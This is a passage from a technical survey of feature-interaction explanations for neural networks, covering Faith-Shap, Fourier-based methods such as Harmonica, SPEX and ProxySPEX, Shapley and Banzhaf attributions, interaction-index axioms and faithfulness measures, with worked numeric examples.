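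An explanation can also have a high R² and still be systematically wrong on rare masks. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for 11 people that needs at least two of them. A group of k people produces nothing if k is 0 or 1, and otherwise produces k − 0.1 × (number of pairs). An explanation that assigns 1 to each person and −0.1 to each pair is right about every group of two or more, but it predicts 1 instead of 0 for each person working alone, so it doesn't show that the task needs at least two people. Its R² is still 0.99, because the error affects only 11 of the 2,048 possible groups.

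Heavier weights barely correct this. Faith-Shap gives the 11 single-person groups 19 percent of the total weight for partial groups, but it still predicts about 0.95 for them. In an order-two function that treats everyone alike and is exact for the empty group and the full group, lowering the prediction for one person lowers it three times as much for five or six people. The explanation would need higher-order terms to represent the threshold.

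### Estimating the fit from a sample

Computing these fits exactly for a general function requires all 2^n scores. Tsai and colleagues instead draw masks with probability proportional to the Faith-Shap weights and minimize the unweighted squared error on the sample, because the sampling already accounts for the weights. They keep the two exact conditions and add a lasso penalty in their experiments.

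They tested this on film reviews cut to 15 words, scored by BERT, and on a bank-marketing table with 17 columns, scored by a model made of decision trees. They counted how many model calls each method needed before its highest-order terms had an average squared error below 0.001:

| | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 2,781 | 7,368 |
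| Shapley interaction index | 3,960 | 10,422 |

The three indices assign different values to the same interactions, and the experiment compares each estimate with that index's own exact values. The results therefore show how much computation an accurate estimate of each index takes, not which index describes the network best. Part of the difference comes from the estimators, since Tsai and colleagues used regression only for Faith-Shap and sampled random orderings of the variables for the other two.

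### Why a restricted explanation cannot always match

Better weights or more samples cannot remove all the error. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, prove an impossibility theorem about three properties:

- interpretable: the explanation function belongs to a restricted class G, such as functions of order two or less;
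- consistent: the explanation is the same function for every masked input;
- efficient: the explanation is exact on the input it explains, whichever masked input that is.

By the theorem, no method can guarantee all three for every network if some networks lie outside G. To prove this, suppose a method explains a network f outside G with the same function g from G at every masked input. If g were exact on all of these inputs, g and f would be the same function, so f would belong to G. Since f is outside G, g must be wrong on at least one masked input.

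Zhang and colleagues illustrate the practical problem with the example of a diabetic patient who has three positive test results, A, B and C. An AI system recommends 4 units of insulin and explains this by giving A, B and C weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what would happen without C and expects 2 units, but the system recommends 3 and now gives A and B weights of 1.5 each. The doctor may reasonably lose confidence in explanations that change in this way.

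An additive explanation can fit both of these recommendations, with weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 1. But if the system also recommends nothing for a patient with no positive results and 1 unit for A alone or B alone, no additive explanation can give 3 units for A and B together.

Shapley values are efficient but not consistent in this sense. For the unmasked input in the running example, the Shapley value of a is 2.67. If the analyst masks c and recalculates the values for the remaining two variables, the value of a becomes 2. Each set of values adds up to the score of its own input, but the first set predicts 5.33 for the input without c, where the score is 4. The exact AND explanation is consistent and efficient, but it may need 2^n terms, so it falls outside any class that limits the order.

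Like the proof that AND effects can match any scores, the theorem assumes nothing about neural networks. It proves that some network will cause an error, but not how large the error will be. In the running example, the smallest possible R² loss at order two is under 0.02, which many analysts would accept to get a shorter explanation.

### The Fourier basis and truthfulness

Zhang and colleagues propose a weaker condition that a consistent explanation can satisfy. To state it, they use the Fourier basis, a set of functions that record whether the number of masked variables in a set is even or odd. Let x_i be 1 if variable i is present and −1 if it is masked. The basis function for a set S is the product of its x_i, written χ_S. For the pair ab, it equals 1 when both variables are present or both are masked, and −1 when exactly one is present. Any model score is a sum of these functions,

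v = Σ_S F(S)·χ_S,

and the coefficient F(S) is the average of v·χ_S over all masks. (Some papers code a present variable as −1, which reverses the sign of every coefficient of odd order.)

| Set | ∅ | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND effect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fourier coefficient | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

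An exact explanation of this example needs four AND effects or eight Fourier terms. Fourier terms become more convenient when the analyst drops some of them, because they are orthogonal, meaning that the product of two different basis functions averages to zero over all masks. If all masks are weighted equally, a set's best coefficient therefore doesn't depend on which other sets the explanation includes. For example, the coefficient of c is 0.25 at every order, while its Faith-Banzhaf term changes sign. Faith-Banzhaf of order ℓ is the Fourier expansion cut off at order ℓ and rewritten in AND terms, and this rewriting causes the sign changes.

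Orthogonality also makes R² easy to calculate. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error equals the sum of the squared coefficients that the explanation omits. R² is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients it includes divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients, with the constant excluded from both sums. In the running example, the full sum is 3.9375. The third-order term contributes 0.0625, so omitting it gives an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the constant and the terms for a, b and the pair ab gives 0.94, while the additive fit, which has the same number of terms, gives 0.81.

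The weaker condition, truthfulness, requires the explanation to be right about everything that its class of functions can represent. If V is that class, the truthful gap is

‖v − g‖² − min_{h ∈ V} ‖v − h‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the mean square over all masks. The gap compares the explanation's error with the smallest error that any function in V achieves. When V consists of chosen Fourier terms, the gap is the sum of the squared differences between the network's coefficients and the explanation's coefficients on those terms. A gap of zero means that the explanation has the network's own coefficients for every term it is allowed to use. For functions of order ℓ or less, Faith-Banzhaf is therefore the only truthful explanation. The order-two Faith-Shap explanation of the running example has a gap of 0.02, the price of being exact at both ends.

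Zhang and colleagues regard a truthful explanation as true but incomplete, and it can be so incomplete that it explains nothing. Suppose a network scores 1 when an odd number of its ten variables is present and −1 otherwise. Its only non-zero Fourier coefficient has order ten, so the truthful explanation of order two predicts 0 for every mask. The truthful gap and R² are then both zero. A report of truthfulness is therefore informative only alongside R², which indicates how much of the network's behaviour lies outside the chosen class.

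### Harmonica

To find a truthful explanation without scoring every mask, Zhang and colleagues adapt Harmonica, an algorithm from research on tuning machine-learning systems. The analyst lists the Fourier terms that the explanation may use, scores a uniform random sample of masked inputs, and fits the coefficients by regression with a lasso penalty. If s bounds the sum of the absolute Fourier coefficients, and the terms outside the list contribute at most ε/4 to the mean squared score, the required sample size is roughly (s²/ε)·log|C|, where |C| is the length of the list. For terms up to order two, with s and ε fixed, going from 100 to 1,000 variables lengthens the list from 5,051 to 500,501 but increases the required sample by only about half.

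Zhang and colleagues compared Harmonica with LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients (which calculates attributions from the network's gradients), Faith-Shap and other methods. On ImageNet photographs divided into 16 regions, they measured each explanation's root mean squared error over all inputs with at most r regions masked. Harmonica had the lowest error for every r above 1. On film reviews with whole sentences as variables, it had the lowest error for every r.

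The paper's abstract reports an error up to 31.8 times lower than that of other techniques. That figure is for a variant called Harmonica-anchor, which loses some consistency because it fits separate functions to different groups of masked inputs. Zhang and colleagues compared nine such functions with a single set of Integrated Gradients attributions on ImageNet at r = 1, where each photograph has only 17 inputs, 16 masked and one unmasked. Nine functions have a large advantage on so few inputs, and Integrated Gradients has no interaction terms and is not fitted to masked scores. The factor of 31.8 therefore does not show the typical benefit of Harmonica or of interactions.

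The truthful gaps are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured them over all Fourier terms up to order three:

| | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica, order three | 0.174 | 0.246 |
| Harmonica, order two | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 15.528 | 0.430 |
| SHAP | 1.390 | 2.023 |
| LIME | 5.343 | 0.738 |

Order-three Harmonica has the smallest gap on both datasets, but it is the only method in the table that can represent third-order terms. Among the order-two methods, Faith-Shap had a smaller gap than Harmonica on ImageNet. In theory, an order-two explanation with the network's own coefficients has the smallest possible gap at that order, so order-two Harmonica must have estimated some coefficients inaccurately. The lasso penalty and the limited sample are possible causes. Faith-Shap's very large gap on film reviews also seems to come from estimation error rather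 than from its weights.

### Searching for interactions in long inputs

All the regressions so far include every permitted term. For 1,000 variables, that means about half a million terms at order two and 167 million at order three. If only a few hundred of them matter, an analyst can save most of the work by choosing masks that help locate them.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) does this for AND effects, which it calls Möbius coefficients. Its algorithm masks variables in groups, so each effect it calculates is the sum of several original effects. If the analyst always masks a and b together in the running example, only four scores are needed: 0 with nothing present, 4 with a and b, 0 with c, and 6 with all three. The joint effect of the group and c is 6 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 2, which is the sum of the effects of ac, bc and abc. Of these three, only abc has a non-zero effect,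 so the sum equals that effect.

To find which set produced the 2, the algorithm repeats the measurement with additional variables masked. An effect disappears from the sum if its set contains one of them, so the algorithm identifies the set by noting which masks remove the effect. It can then subtract the known effect from other sums. If the analyst masks b and c together instead, the joint effect of a and that group is 6 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 4. Subtracting the 2 for abc leaves 2, which is the effect of ab. The design borrows from group testing, which began with a proposal to pool soldiers' blood samples to find the few infected soldiers with fewer tests.

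If K effects are non-zero and their sets are random, the algorithm recovers all of them from a number of scores proportional to K·n. If no effect has an order above t, a number proportional to K·t·log n is enough. Kang and colleagues computed every AND effect for three models with about 20 variables each, as evidence that real models have few important effects. A few thousand effects out of roughly a million brought R² close to 1. Fairly short AND explanations therefore exist for these models, but this does not test whether the algorithm finds them from a small sample.

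In practice it often doesn't. Kang and colleagues report in the later SPEX paper that the algorithm fails because it amplifies noise, and the small effects it treats as zero act as noise. As noted earlier, independent errors of variance σ² in the scores give an AND effect of order k an error variance of 2^k·σ². A Fourier coefficient is an average over all the scores, so its error variance is σ²/2^n whatever its order.

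SPEX therefore searches for Fourier coefficients. It chooses masks so that each measured quantity is the sum of many coefficients, of which ideally only one is large. It then switches a chosen set of variables in each mask, from present to masked or the reverse, and scores the masks again. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched variables, so the pattern of signs over many switches identifies the set. Small coefficients in the same sum can make some of these signs wrong. Kang and colleagues therefore take the switches from an error-correcting code, which makes it possible to identify the set despite some wrong signs. After identifying a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the other sums and continues the search.

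SPEX needs about C·2^b·t·log₂(n) model calls, where C is the number of separate groupings, 2^b is the number of sums per grouping, and t limits how many errors the code can correct and, roughly, the order. Kang and colleagues set C to 3, b to 8 (256 sums per grouping) and t to 5. For n = 1,000 variables this comes to about 38,000 calls, which is far fewer than the number of possible interactions but still a lot of computation for a large language model. They also warn that SPEX can fail if the scores have no sparse Fourier expansion.

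They estimated R² from 10,000 random masks per input. On short inputs, high-order Faith-Banzhaf was about as faithful as SPEX, but its running time grew rapidly with input length. On longer inputs, they could compare SPEX only with additive methods, and SPEX had a higher R² on all three datasets. These results apply to heavily masked inputs. A random mask of a 1,000-word review nearly always leaves between 450 and 550 words, so a high R² would be almost no evidence about how well SPEX predicts the effect of removing five words.

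Kang and colleagues also found that a lasso regression on Fourier terms usually gave more faithful explanations than the regressions on AND terms used for Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap. Up to a given order, the two kinds of terms can represent exactly the same functions, so the difference must come from how well each method estimates them.

An analyst can convert a Fourier explanation into AND effects, which are easier to read, but a short and accurate explanation may become long and less reliable. One Fourier term of order five becomes as many as 32 AND terms, and its coefficient is multiplied by 32 in the term that includes all five inputs. An error of 0.01 in the coefficient then becomes an error of 0.32 in that AND effect.

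### Using decision trees as an intermediate model

Butler and colleagues reduce the number of calls with ProxySPEX, which exploits the tendency of the sets with the largest Fourier coefficients to be nested. To test for this tendency, they took 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9. They then removed one variable at a time from each set with a large coefficient. On average, the smaller set also had a large coefficient more than 80 percent of the time.

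ProxySPEX first scores uniformly random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the scores. The model's prediction is the sum of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree that splits on one variable and then on another represents nested interactions. The algorithm calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on the two tasks. A final regression on the original scores adjusts the coefficients if this improves the predictions.

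Butler and colleagues interpret the nesting as a property of language models, whose high-order interactions come with lower-order ones. It may partly be a property of the Fourier basis. A network whose only effect is an AND effect of order three has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three variables. By the measure above, it would be perfectly nested even though it has no lower-order AND effects. Nesting is equally useful for finding the coefficients whatever its cause, but it doesn't establish that the network builds complex interactions from simpler ones.

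In their tests, Butler and colleagues used α·n·log₂(n) masks, with α between 2 and 8. The table compares this count with the SPEX formula at the settings above.

| Variables | SPEX | ProxySPEX, α = 2 | ProxySPEX, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25,500 | 1,300 | 5,300 |
| 500 | 34,400 | 9,000 | 35,900 |
| 1,000 | 38,300 | 19,900 | 79,700 |

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth of the calls that SPEX needs for the same R². Total time fell by less, about threefold on a small sentiment classifier and fivefold on CLIP, because training the trees also takes time. The reduction in calls is less certain at 1,000 variables, beyond the 512 that Butler and colleagues tested. At that size, the ProxySPEX formula gives about half as many calls as the SPEX formula if α is 2, but about twice as many if α is 8. The SPEX column grows slowly because it is calculated on the assumption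 that 256 sums per grouping are enough at any length. If longer inputs have a larger number of important interactions, SPEX will need more sums too.

On the four datasets, ProxySPEX was on average 15 to 25 percent more faithful than an additive explanation fitted by lasso to the same masks. The gap widened as the sample grew, since more data cannot help an additive explanation represent interactions. SPEX became competitive with the additive explanation only at the larger sample sizes, so the additive explanation can be more faithful when the sample is small. In simulations where the important interactions were few but not nested, ProxySPEX did worse because its trees predicted poorly. The interactions extracted from such trees may describe the trees rather than the network.

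## Turning interactions into attributions

Many readers want one number per variable rather than a list of interactions. To get these numbers, an analyst has to divide each interaction among the variables involved. But if a network has any interactions, no set of single-variable scores can match its output on every masked input.

### When one number per variable is enough

An additive explanation satisfies the matching condition if and only if every AND interaction of order two or more is zero.

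If all those interactions are zero, the AND explanation contains only the constant and the single effects, so it is additive and matches every score. Conversely, suppose an additive explanation matches every score. Its constant and single terms, together with a zero for every larger set, solve the equations that define the AND interactions. Those equations have exactly one solution, so the network's interactions of order two or more are all zero.

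A single non-zero interaction therefore makes every set of single-variable scores wrong on some masked input, whatever method produced them. But the error may be small. The argument that gave a minimum error of 0.5 for the pair ab extends to any set T of two or more variables. The error is at least |I(T)|/2^|T| on some masked input that keeps only members of T. For an interaction of 2 among ten variables, this minimum is only about 0.002.

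The theorem doesn't carry over to explanations that mix AND and OR terms. Suppose two words each add 1 to the score and do not interact. An OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of 1 for the pair also add 1 when only one word is present and 2 when both are. The absolute effects total 2 whether the explanation uses these pair effects or the two single-word effects, so the penalty that Li and Zhang use to select short explanations is the same for both. A pair that appears in a mixed explanation may therefore not interact, which the analyst can check by calculating the pair's second difference.

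### Shapley and Banzhaf values as shares of interactions

The most common single-variable attribution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Starting from the fully masked input, the analyst restores the variables one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the score. A variable's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all orders. In the running example, restoring a raises the score by 1 in three of the six orders, by 3 in one and by 5 in two, so its Shapley value is 16/6, or 2.67. The values for b and c are 2.67 and 0.67.

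Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove that the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among its members:

φ(i) = Σ_{S ∋ i} [I_and(S) + I_or(S)] / |S|.

When variables return in a random order, an AND effect appears once the last member of its set returns, and an OR effect appears once the first does. Every member is as likely as the others to be first or last, so on average they share each effect equally. With the AND effects of the running example, a gets 1 + 2/2 + 2/3 = 2.67, and c gets only its third of the effect of all three variables, which is 2/3.

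The formula gives the same Shapley values for every exact division of the scores between AND and OR terms, so ties between explanations don't affect them. For example, the three-term explanation found earlier, with an OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of 3 for the pair ab, gives input a the value 1/2 + 3/2 + 2/3, which is again 2.67.

The three Shapley values add up to 6, but they predict a score of 5.33 when only a and b are kept, and the actual score is 4. The extra 1.33 is the two-thirds share of the third-order effect assigned to a and b, which is absent when c is masked. A reader also can't recover the interactions from the values. A network that simply added 2.67 for a, 2.67 for b and 0.67 for c would have the same Shapley values, but in the running example c adds nothing unless both a and b are present.

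Zheng and colleagues show that the Banzhaf value, the average change in output from unmasking a variable over all masks of the others, also gives each variable a share of every interaction it belongs to. Unmasking a variable triggers an AND effect among the variables in S only if the other |S| − 1 are already present. This happens in one of their 2^(|S|−1) possible masks, so the variable receives 1/2^(|S|−1) of the effect. Its share of an OR effect is the same, because unmasking it triggers the effect only if the other members are all masked.

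| Order of the interaction | Shapley share per member | Banzhaf share per member | Total that Banzhaf assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 75% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 31% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 2% |

The Banzhaf values in the example, 2.5, 2.5 and 0.5, add up to 5.5 because they leave a quarter of the third-order effect unassigned. The Shapley value accounts for the whole output but overstates the contribution of high-order interactions on most masks, where those interactions are absent. The Banzhaf value better predicts the output on typical masks but doesn't account for all of the output.

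### Why the axioms don't settle the terms for pairs

An analyst can preserve more of the network's behaviour by giving terms to pairs as well as to single variables. Researchers call a rule for calculating such terms an interaction index, and they usually justify one by four axioms:

- linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two others, its terms are the same weighted sum of theirs;
- symmetry: variables that always have the same effect get the same terms;
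- dummy: a variable that never changes the score gets no effects;
- efficiency: all the terms, apart from the constant, add up to v(N) − v(∅).

For single-variable scores, these axioms determine the Shapley value. Linearity means the analyst needs only a rule for dividing one AND effect at a time. The dummy axiom means variables outside the effect's set get nothing, symmetry makes the members' shares equal, and efficiency makes the shares add up to the whole effect, so each of the set's k members gets 1/k of the effect.

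The same argument fails once pairs have terms of their own. If a pair has an AND effect of 1, and each member gets x and the pair gets y, the axioms require only that 2x + y = 1. The natural choice is to give the whole effect to the pair, but some methods divide it differently. Integrated Hessians, introduced in *Explaining Explanations*, calculates interactions from the network's gradients. For the product x1·x2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of 0, it gives half of the effect to the pair and a quarter to each member. The axioms even permit y = 0 for every pair, so an index that reports Shapley values and no interactions satisfies all four.

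*SHAP-IQ* (2023) describes how much choice of index remains when efficiency is not required. Every index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom is a weighted sum of differences like the second difference, each measured with a different set of other variables present. For a and b, the second difference is 2 when c is masked and 4 when c is present. The three axioms allow different weighted averages of these two values. Weights of 1 and 0 give 2, the AND effect, while equal weights give 3, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give 2.67.

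Researchers have therefore added more axioms. The Shapley interaction index uses a recursive axiom: the interaction of a and b equals the Shapley value of a when b is always present, minus the Shapley value of a when b is always masked. Restoring a raises the score by 3 or 5 when b is present, which averages to 4, and by 1 when b is masked, so the interaction is 4 − 1 = 3. The Banzhaf interaction index applies the same recursion to Banzhaf values.

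*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) replaces the recursive axiom with efficiency and an axiom called interaction distribution. Under interaction distribution, terms below the highest permitted order exclude all effects of larger sets, so the highest-order terms must include them. When pairs are the largest sets allowed, a single variable's term is its effect when all other variables are masked. A pair's term averages the second difference over all orders of the variables, keeping only the other variables that come before both members of the pair. In the example, c comes before both a and b in a third of the orders, which gives (2/3)·2 + (1/3)·4 = 2.67.

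| Order-two index | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | Sum | Largest error | R² over masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 5 | −1.29 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10.5 | 4.5 | −0.87 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

All three indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but only Shapley–Taylor is also efficient. It is exact when zero, one or all three variables are present, and 0.67 too high for each pair. Faith-Shap also satisfies all four axioms, and its largest error at this order is 0.33.

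The Shapley interaction index does badly here because its single terms are the full Shapley values. These already add up to 6 and include half of each pair's effect, so adding the pair terms counts much of the interaction twice. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that this lack of efficiency can inflate interactions or give them seemingly wrong signs. An analyst who reports only the 3 for a and b can fairly defend it as a sensible average of 2 and 4 that need not be added to the other terms, but this gives up the claim that the terms together reproduce the scores.

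Efficiency can also mean different things in different papers. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) distinguishes an axiom called efficiency, which concerns an index's single terms, from "interaction efficiency", which concerns the sum of all terms. The Shapley interaction index satisfies the first but not the second. A variant called n-SII corrects the sum. At order two, it subtracts half of each pair term from the single terms of both variables in the pair, which leaves 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33 for a, b and c. These are also the Faith-Shap terms, although the two indices generally differ when there are more than three variables.

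Tsai and colleagues find the additional axioms less natural than the original four. They argue that the recursive axiom serves mainly to make the index unique, and that interaction distribution favours the highest-order terms over the rest. Dhamdhere and colleagues accept that the highest-order terms are a mixture, and point out that raising the limit reduces the mixing but lengthens the explanation. If the limit equals the number of variables, the Shapley–Taylor terms are exactly the AND effects.

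In their survey of single-variable methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, and that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their conclusion holds if the axioms are the only standard. But if the analyst states the masked inputs on which an explanation should predict the network's scores, the indices make different predictions, which can be compared with the actual scores to see which are closer.

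### Attributions for groups of variables

Attributions also depend on what counts as one variable. If a and b are again the two halves of a hyphenated word, the word raises the score by 4 if it returns before c and by 6 if it returns after c, so its Shapley value is 5. The separate values of a and b add up to 5.33. The totals differ because a and b, as two of three variables, get two thirds of the third-order effect of 2, while the word, as one of two variables, gets half of it.

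Splitting a unit into more pieces can therefore raise its share. If a word and one neighbour have a joint effect, each gets half. If a tokenizer cuts the word into five pieces and the effect needs all of them, the pieces together get five sixths. Banzhaf values avoid this problem when the analyst merges two variables, since 2.5 + 2.5 equals the merged word's value of 5. This property, called 2-efficiency, doesn't extend to larger groups. Merging all three variables gives 6, while their separate Banzhaf values add up to 5.5.

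A group's value is also different from an interaction. *Explaining Explanations* distinguishes a group's total contribution from how much its members' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If two words each add 1 independently, their total contribution is 2, but they have no interaction.

Zheng and colleagues define the attribution of a group, which they call a coalition, by extending the formula for the Shapley value:

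φ(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} (|S|/|T|) · [I_and(T) + I_or(T)].

A group's attribution counts only interactions that contain the whole group, and the group gets a share of each in proportion to its size. For a and b, the pair's effect contributes 2 and the third-order effect contributes 1.33, for a total of 3.33. Zheng and colleagues prove that the members' Shapley values add up to this attribution plus a conflict term, which is the sum of the members' shares of every interaction that contains some but not all of the group. In the example, the single effects of a and b give a conflict term of 1 + 1 = 2, so the Shapley values add up to 3.33 + 2 = 5.33.

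The algebra is correct, but it doesn't explain the conflict created by merging variables, which Zheng and colleagues use to introduce the problem. The merged word has a value of 5, not 3.33. The gap between 5 and 5.33 comes from the third-order effect, which their conflict term excludes because it contains the whole group. In general, merging changes the group's total through interactions that contain at least two variables in the group and at least one outside it. If a network's only interaction were an effect of 6 for all three variables, the conflict term for a and b would be zero, but merging them would lower their total from 4 to 3.

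To judge whether a group is a real unit for the network, Zheng and colleagues compare the strength of the interactions that contain all of it with the strength of those that contain any of it. For a whole group, the measure is

Q(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} (|S|/|T|)·M(T) / Σ_{T ∩ S ≠ ∅} (|T ∩ S|/|T|)·M(T),

where M(T) = |I_and(T)| + |I_or(T)|. Q is 1 if the variables never act separately and 0 if no interaction contains them all. Two related measures, R and R′, make the comparison for each member of the group.

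Zheng and colleagues first trained small networks on 20 artificial functions with known interactions. Q averaged 0.95 for groups that act only as a whole, 0.59 for groups that sometimes do, and 0.01 for groups that never do. They then fine-tuned BERT-large to classify film reviews, and Q was 0.74 for "mesmerizing performances" but 0.43 for "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in two. The artificial functions are better evidence because their true groups are known. The review phrases show that Q can agree with a reader's sense of a phrase, which is evidence of plausibility.

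Unlike the Shapley value, Q depends on how the analyst divides the scores between AND and OR terms. With the four AND effects of the running example, Q for a and b is 3.33/5.33, or 0.63. With the three-term explanation, which contains no separate effects of a or b, Q is 1 and the group's attribution is 5.33. Both explanations are exact and have the same penalty, so the selection procedure could return either. Before calling a group a real unit, the analyst should calculate the range of Q across all tied explanations.

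### Negative interactions and undervalued variables

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that efficiency itself can mislead. They rewrite the Shapley value as the variable's effect on an otherwise masked input plus a weighted sum of second differences:

φ(i) = v(i) − v(∅) + Σ_{j ≠ i} Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i,j}} w(|T|)·I_ij(T).

Here I_ij(T) is the second difference of i and j with the variables in T present, and w(t) = 1/[n·C(n−1, t)]. For a in the running example, the value is 1 + (1/3)(2 + 0) + (1/6)(4 + 2) = 2.67. Negative second differences, which occur when variables overlap, lower the value.

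Game theorists call v convex if adding a variable to a set raises v at least as much as adding it to any subset of that set. Chang and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when no second difference is negative. For convex scores with v(∅) = 0, the Shapley values of any set S add up to at least v(S). This is useful when players divide earnings, because no group could earn more by leaving. When the sums are used to predict masked scores, however, any errors must be overestimates, as they are in the running example, which is convex.

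Overlapping variables create the opposite situation. Chang and colleagues use eight variables, each 0 or 1, and the function

max(x1, x2, x3, 4·x4) + max(6·x5, 6·x6, 6·x7, 7·x8).

Alone, variable 8 raises the output by 7 and variable 4 raises it by 4. But variable 8 has a Shapley value of 2.5, lower than variable 4's 3.25, because it shares most of its effect with three near-substitutes. Similarly, saturation can cause two strong inputs to the same sigmoid function to each receive less attribution than a weaker input that isn't paired with a strong one.

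The proposed remedy, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), replaces each negative second difference in the formula with zero. Variables 8 and 4 then get attributions of 7 and 4. On photographs cut into 400 patches, Chang and colleagues restored patches in order of attribution until the classifier's output nearly matched the original. API needed 203 patches on average, compared with 272 for KernelSHAP, a regression-based estimate of Shapley values, and 343 for Integrated Gradients. This is good evidence that API ranks patches usefully for recovering the classifier's output.

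The argument that Shapley values undervalue variable 8 is less convincing. Removing variable 8 from the full input lowers the output by only 1, while removing variable 4 lowers it by 3. Whether 8 matters more than 4 depends on whether we measure a variable by its effect alone or by how much the output falls without it. Here API measures the first, and its values add up to 32 although the output is 11. Both sets of values predict masked scores worse than guessing the average, with an R² over masks of −1.2 for Shapley and −15.3 for API.

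API also violates linearity. Suppose the analyst explains −v instead of v. For log-odds with two classes, this means explaining the other class. Every negative second difference in the example then becomes positive, and API equals the Shapley value, so variable 4 ranks above variable 8 in absolute size. Chang and colleagues caution that discarding negative interactions could misrepresent variables in regression problems, where a decrease in the output is meaningful.

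This dispute arises only when the analyst reduces a variable's interactions to one number. An interaction explanation keeps them separate. Here, four terms reproduce the function exactly: an OR effect of 1 for variables 1 to 4, a single effect of 3 for variable 4, an OR effect of 6 for variables 5 to 8, and a single effect of 1 for variable 8. These terms show that variable 8 can supply 7 alone and that any one of variables 5 to 7 can replace 6 of it.

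### What one score per pair cannot represent

Scores for pairs lose information too. Aghilar and colleagues show this with a function of three binary inputs that returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If random bits replace masked inputs, the average output is 1/2 unless all three inputs are present, in which case it is 0 or 1. The only AND effects are therefore a constant of 1/2 and a third-order effect of plus or minus 1/2.

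Their theorem concerns the pair scores that different indices give for this function. Some indices, including the Shapley interaction index, give each pair plus or minus 1/4, although no pair has a joint effect of its own. Others, including Shapley–Taylor, give each pair zero, so anyone who reads only the pair scores will miss the interaction. Shapley–Taylor gives these zeros only if it includes terms of order three. If the limit is order two, efficiency forces the index to distribute the third-order effect among smaller sets, and each pair gets plus or minus 1/6.

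Aghilar and colleagues describe the theorem as an exact failure on one minimal function, not a universal impossibility. It applies to reports that include no interactions larger than pairs. The AND explanation represents the same function exactly with two terms, one a scalar score for a set of three inputs.

Their alternative gives each variable three numbers, based on how much adding the variable reduces the prediction error when different sets of other variables are already present. Uniqueness is the smallest reduction across these sets. Redundancy is the reduction from the variable alone minus the smallest reduction, and synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction from the variable alone. In the three-input function, each variable has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2.

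The same three quantities, calculated from changes in the score instead of the error, clarify the example with the maximum. Variable 8 has a uniqueness of 1 and a redundancy of 6, and variable 4 has a uniqueness of 3 and a redundancy of 1. These differences explain why the two questions about the variables' importance have different answers.

Aghilar and colleagues also applied the method to ten attention heads, components that move information between words, in the language model GPT-2. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. One head improved the result by 0.15 when it was the only one of the ten left active, but worsened it by 1.21 in its least favourable context, an effect that testing the head alone would have missed.

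Three numbers per variable can show that it works with others, but they still don't identify which ones. If six inputs form two separate triples of this kind, and both triples have the same output, all six inputs have the same profile regardless of how they are grouped. The smallest and largest reductions also each depend on a single context, so calculating them exactly requires all 2^n masked inputs. A sample that misses the least favourable context makes a variable look more unique than it is.

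## Whether matching is necessary or sufficient for stronger faithfulness

An explanation that keeps all its interactions avoids the losses that come with attributions. If it also satisfies the matching condition, it gives the network's score on every masked version of one input. People often want to claim more, for example that the explanation shows how the network will score the next patient, or which of the network's internal parts produced the answer. For each such claim, we can ask whether matching the masked scores is necessary and whether it is sufficient.

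### Stronger notions of faithfulness

One stronger notion requires the explanation to predict what the network does with other inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use two probabilities to measure this for classifiers. Suppose a network labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is that it contains a zebra. Consistency is the probability that another photograph with the same explanation gets the same label. Sufficiency is the probability that another photograph containing a zebra gets the same label, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree. Both depend on which photographs the network receives. If an explanation of an animal recognizer ignores marsupials, it may do well on photographs from North America but badly on photographs from Australia.

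*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures prediction with an observer, which is a second language model. The observer guesses how the first model will answer a related question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The metric is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

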